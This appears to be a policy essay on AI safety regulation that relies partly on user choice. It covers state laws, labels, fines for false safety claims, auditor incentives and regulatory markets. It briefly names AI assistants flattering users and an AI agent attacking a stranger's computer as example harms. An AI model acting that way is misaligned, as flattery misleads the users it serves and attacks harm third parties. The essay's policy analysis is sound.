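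Users who gave up AI in protest would have little direct influence on New York's regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to share the cost of running the AI office, based on the office's expenses. In the conditional-trust model, an idle regulator loses its revenue when users leave, but this one would keep its budget. Its survival therefore wouldn't depend on AI products being popular, but dissatisfied users would have to put pressure on it through politicians and the press.

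### Labels and filters

A graded label shows the result where people choose, so they can check it at a glance. It may also reach users who would never read a report. None of the three state laws requires such a label. The restaurant and trust-seal cases suggest that an AI label should come from an independent tester, appear in the app store or on the sign-up page, and show a bad result as prominently as a good one.

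The French music service Deezer, for example, now lets listeners filter out fully AI-generated tracks. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the company reports that it receives nearly 90,000 of these tracks a day, and that it detects and labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations. Listeners need the help, because 97 percent of people in a 2025 survey that Deezer commissioned from the polling firm Ipsos couldn't tell AI music from human music. A filter is also easier to use than a label, since a listener chooses once and Deezer applies that choice to every song.

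AI tracks make up only 1 to 3 percent of streams, but this can't be attributed to the filter, because Deezer was already keeping the tracks out of its recommendations. Listeners also couldn't have stopped the worst problem, fraud, by avoiding AI music. In 2025 up to 85 percent of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent. People used machines to play the tracks and collected royalties that would otherwise have gone to musicians.

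Deezer's task is also easier than labeling AI systems for safety, because it only has to establish whether a track came from an AI generator, while a safety label has to sum up many kinds of failure, some of them rare. Even Deezer's task becomes harder when new generators appear. The EU's marking rule could help other services copy the filter, because they could read the marks instead of building their own detectors, but people who want to deceive listeners will try to remove the marks.

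### Penalties for false safety claims

Users can reward a promise only if they have some reason to believe it. All three state laws forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. This should make the information users rely on more accurate, and it adds a penalty for careless developers that pretend to be careful.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a false safety claim earns a developer $5 million. A fine of $1 million wouldn't deter it even if exposure were certain. If the developer had $500 million in annual revenue and exposure also drove away 1 percent of its customers, it would lose another $5 million in a year. The total loss of $6 million would deter the lie only if the chance of exposure were above 83 percent. California's bill originally set the maximum fine at $10 million, but the legislature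 cut it to $1 million. With the higher fine and the same loss of customers, any chance of exposure above one in three would have been enough.

Prosecutors also have to overcome an exemption for a developer's good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. The exemption is fair to a company that made an honest mistake about a new technology, but it makes enforcement more expensive. Only the state can bring a case, because these laws give customers no right to sue, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

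Regulators can use ordinary consumer law against some false claims about everyday performance. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The commission said the detector was right only 53 percent of the time on general text. Regulators can easily disprove a specific number, but it is much harder for them to prosecute a company for calling its assistant "responsible". They could therefore require developers that advertise safety to name the test behind the claim.

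New York's law also lets the attorney general fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety plan. The threat of a fine makes the plans more credible to customers, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague plan is hard to violate. Discerning customers could counter this by preferring developers with demanding plans. Few individuals will read the plans, so this pressure would probably have to come from business buyers or from ratings.

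### Making it easier to leave

A user who learns that another assistant is safer may still not switch because her files are with her current one. In an earlier example, switching gained a user $2 a month but took $30 worth of effort, which she needed 15 months to recover. If she could transfer her files and preferences automatically and the effort fell to $6, she would need only three months. More users would then act on what they know, which would raise the discerning share.

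European data protection law already gives people a right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided to a company, and in some cases to have it sent directly to another company. Regulators' guidance excludes from this right any conclusions the company has drawn from the data, which may be the most useful part of what an AI assistant remembers. The three state laws on advanced AI don't deal with switching providers.

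A right to switch helps people move to any assistant they want, including one that flatters them more. It also creates a privacy risk, because the new developer receives years of private conversations at once. And if easy switching led to a price war, developers would have less to lose by cheating. The right is most useful to people who already have good information and stay with their current assistant only because leaving is a nuisance.

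### Audits and who pays for them

Most users can't judge a safety plan, but they could use an independent auditor's verdict on whether the developer follows it. New York's governor signed a law in December 2025 that required a yearly third-party audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but a later amendment removed the requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies Illinois as the only one of the three states that requires independent audits.

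From 2028, a large developer in Illinois will have to hire an auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own safety plan. A developer could pass by carefully following a weak plan, so users can't take a good audit as proof that a model is safe.

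#### The experiment in Gujarat

Paying auditors a fee that doesn't depend on the result may not make them independent. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to choose and pay outside auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

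Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent actually did. The new arrangement made auditors 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Pollution is also easier to measure than AI safety. A second team can visit a chimney and take another reading, while two competent AI auditors might disagree about whether a developer's internal controls are adequate. Still, under the old system in Gujarat, as under the one in Illinois, the company being examined could choose somebody else next time.

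#### Making honest audits pay

Suppose an AI auditor earns a profit of $300,000 a year from each client and expects to keep each one for four more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, writing it costs the auditor $600,000 on average. The rule against tying the fee to the result doesn't remove this cost.

A state could offset an auditor's incentive to conceal serious problems by repeating some audits and banning any auditor that had done so. An auditor with ten such clients would lose $12 million in future profit if banned. A 5 percent chance of being caught would therefore mean an expected loss of $600,000, and any higher chance would make honesty more profitable than concealment. This resembles Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentive, which takes back a private regulator's payment if it missed a problem. Both schemes require a second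 examination, which New York's new research center might eventually carry out.

A state could also copy Gujarat by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fund that developers pay into. New York already has a way to collect the money, since large developers share the costs of its AI office. Developers might object that an auditor they didn't choose may lack the expertise to understand their systems or may not keep their secrets.

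A shortage of auditors makes all of this harder in practice. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. A draft of California's law would have delayed audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If only two or three firms can do the work, a state can't easily ban one of them. Alalawi and colleagues recommend subsidies for promising evaluators and more expertise inside government, which would reduce the cost of enforcement over time.

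### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose giving private firms a larger role in regulation. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which would write and enforce detailed rules. The regulators would compete for clients, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

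Private regulators could pay for scarce experts and change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. Competition would also reward them for finding cheaper ways to reach the same standard, which would lower the cost of enforcement. Discerning users could strengthen the system by choosing products overseen by strict regulators, which they couldn't do if a single national agency oversaw every product.

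A proposed expansion of New York's law would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and give officials more authority to scrutinise how developers build their models, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Hadfield and Clark's scheme would go further, because the private firms that check developers would also write the rules.

One objection is that AI companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Licensing regulators is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if the government can tell when a regulator is failing. The government can do that for car accidents, which are frequent and visible. It is much harder for a catastrophe that may never have happened before, because lax and strict regulators would both have perfect records until the first one occurred.

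The market for regulating the largest developers would also be small. If three regulators shared five clients, at least one would depend on a single client for all of its income and would find it hard to be strict with that client. The government might hesitate to close a regulator that nobody could replace. Regulatory markets look more promising for the thousands of companies that build products on existing models, because a regulator could lose one of these clients without going out of business, and the government would have enough cases to compare results.

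### Which risks to leave to users

How much regulators should rely on user choice to deal with a failure of an AI product depends on whether users can notice the failure in time, whether they bear the harm themselves, and how bad the harm could be.

| Risk | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Poor writing, an annoying tone, code that doesn't run, unwanted AI music | Informed choice |
| Wrong medical or voting advice, flattery, misuse of the user's own data | Choice backed by tests and penalties |
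| Biased decisions about other people, fraud, cyberattacks, help with weapons | Rules that hold whatever users prefer |

#### Informed choice

People disagree about tone and taste, and they find out quickly whether an assistant suits them. A regulator that set standards for these things would spend money to make some users worse off. To choose well on these matters, users probably need only honest descriptions of assistants and an easy way to leave one.

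The case against this is that small harms add up. A fault that costs each of a million users 10 cents a month does $100,000 of damage, twice what it cost to monitor the developer properly in the earlier example. Some users also can't choose their AI, because an employer or a school has chosen it for them. And an agreeable tone can become flattery, which users are bad at resisting. A regulator could leave a fault to users at first and step in if complaints showed that they couldn't avoid it.

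#### Choice backed by penalties

Users bear most of the harm from bad medical advice or the misuse of their data, so they have a reason to prefer safer products. But they need somebody else to do the testing. A regulator could require standard tests, publish the results, and punish developers that lie about their results or fall below a minimum standard. Users who care more about privacy or accuracy could then pay for products that exceed the minimum. If many of them did, the regulator could inspect less often.

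A critic could reasonably say that this leaves too much to user choice. A wrong dose can be fatal, and the people most likely to follow bad advice may be the least likely to look at a rating. These risks are a reason for regulators to set a strict minimum standard in medicine and use ratings only to compare assistants that meet it. Others could object that even a modest minimum could remove cheap assistants that help people who can't afford a doctor. Whether it would do more harm than good depends on how those assistants compare with no advice at all, which a regulator could test.

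Flattery is the hardest case in which to choose between a label and a binding limit. A developer that reduces flattery may lose customers, so a published score might lead some people to the more flattering product. If that happened, a binding limit would protect users better than a label, although regulators would have to define flattery without banning kindness.

#### Rules that hold whatever users prefer

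Customer choice does little to prevent harm to people who aren't customers. Binding rules can require every developer to test before release and bear the cost, so careful firms don't lose customers to careless ones. For these risks, the penalty alone has to exceed the cost of safety.

Such rules can waste money if regulators overestimate the danger. The $200 million precaution in the earlier example was worthwhile if a trillion-dollar disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $100 million, and the precaution would cost twice what it saved. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely. Strict rules may also favour large developers that can afford lawyers, and they may not reach an open model released abroad. These problems are good reasons to review the rules often and start with the most dangerous capabilities, but they don't make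 customers any better at preventing the harm.

Users can still help enforce these rules by reporting what they see. All three states must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, so a customer whose AI agent attacks a stranger's computer doesn't have to rely on the developer to tell the authorities. However, the agencies must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.
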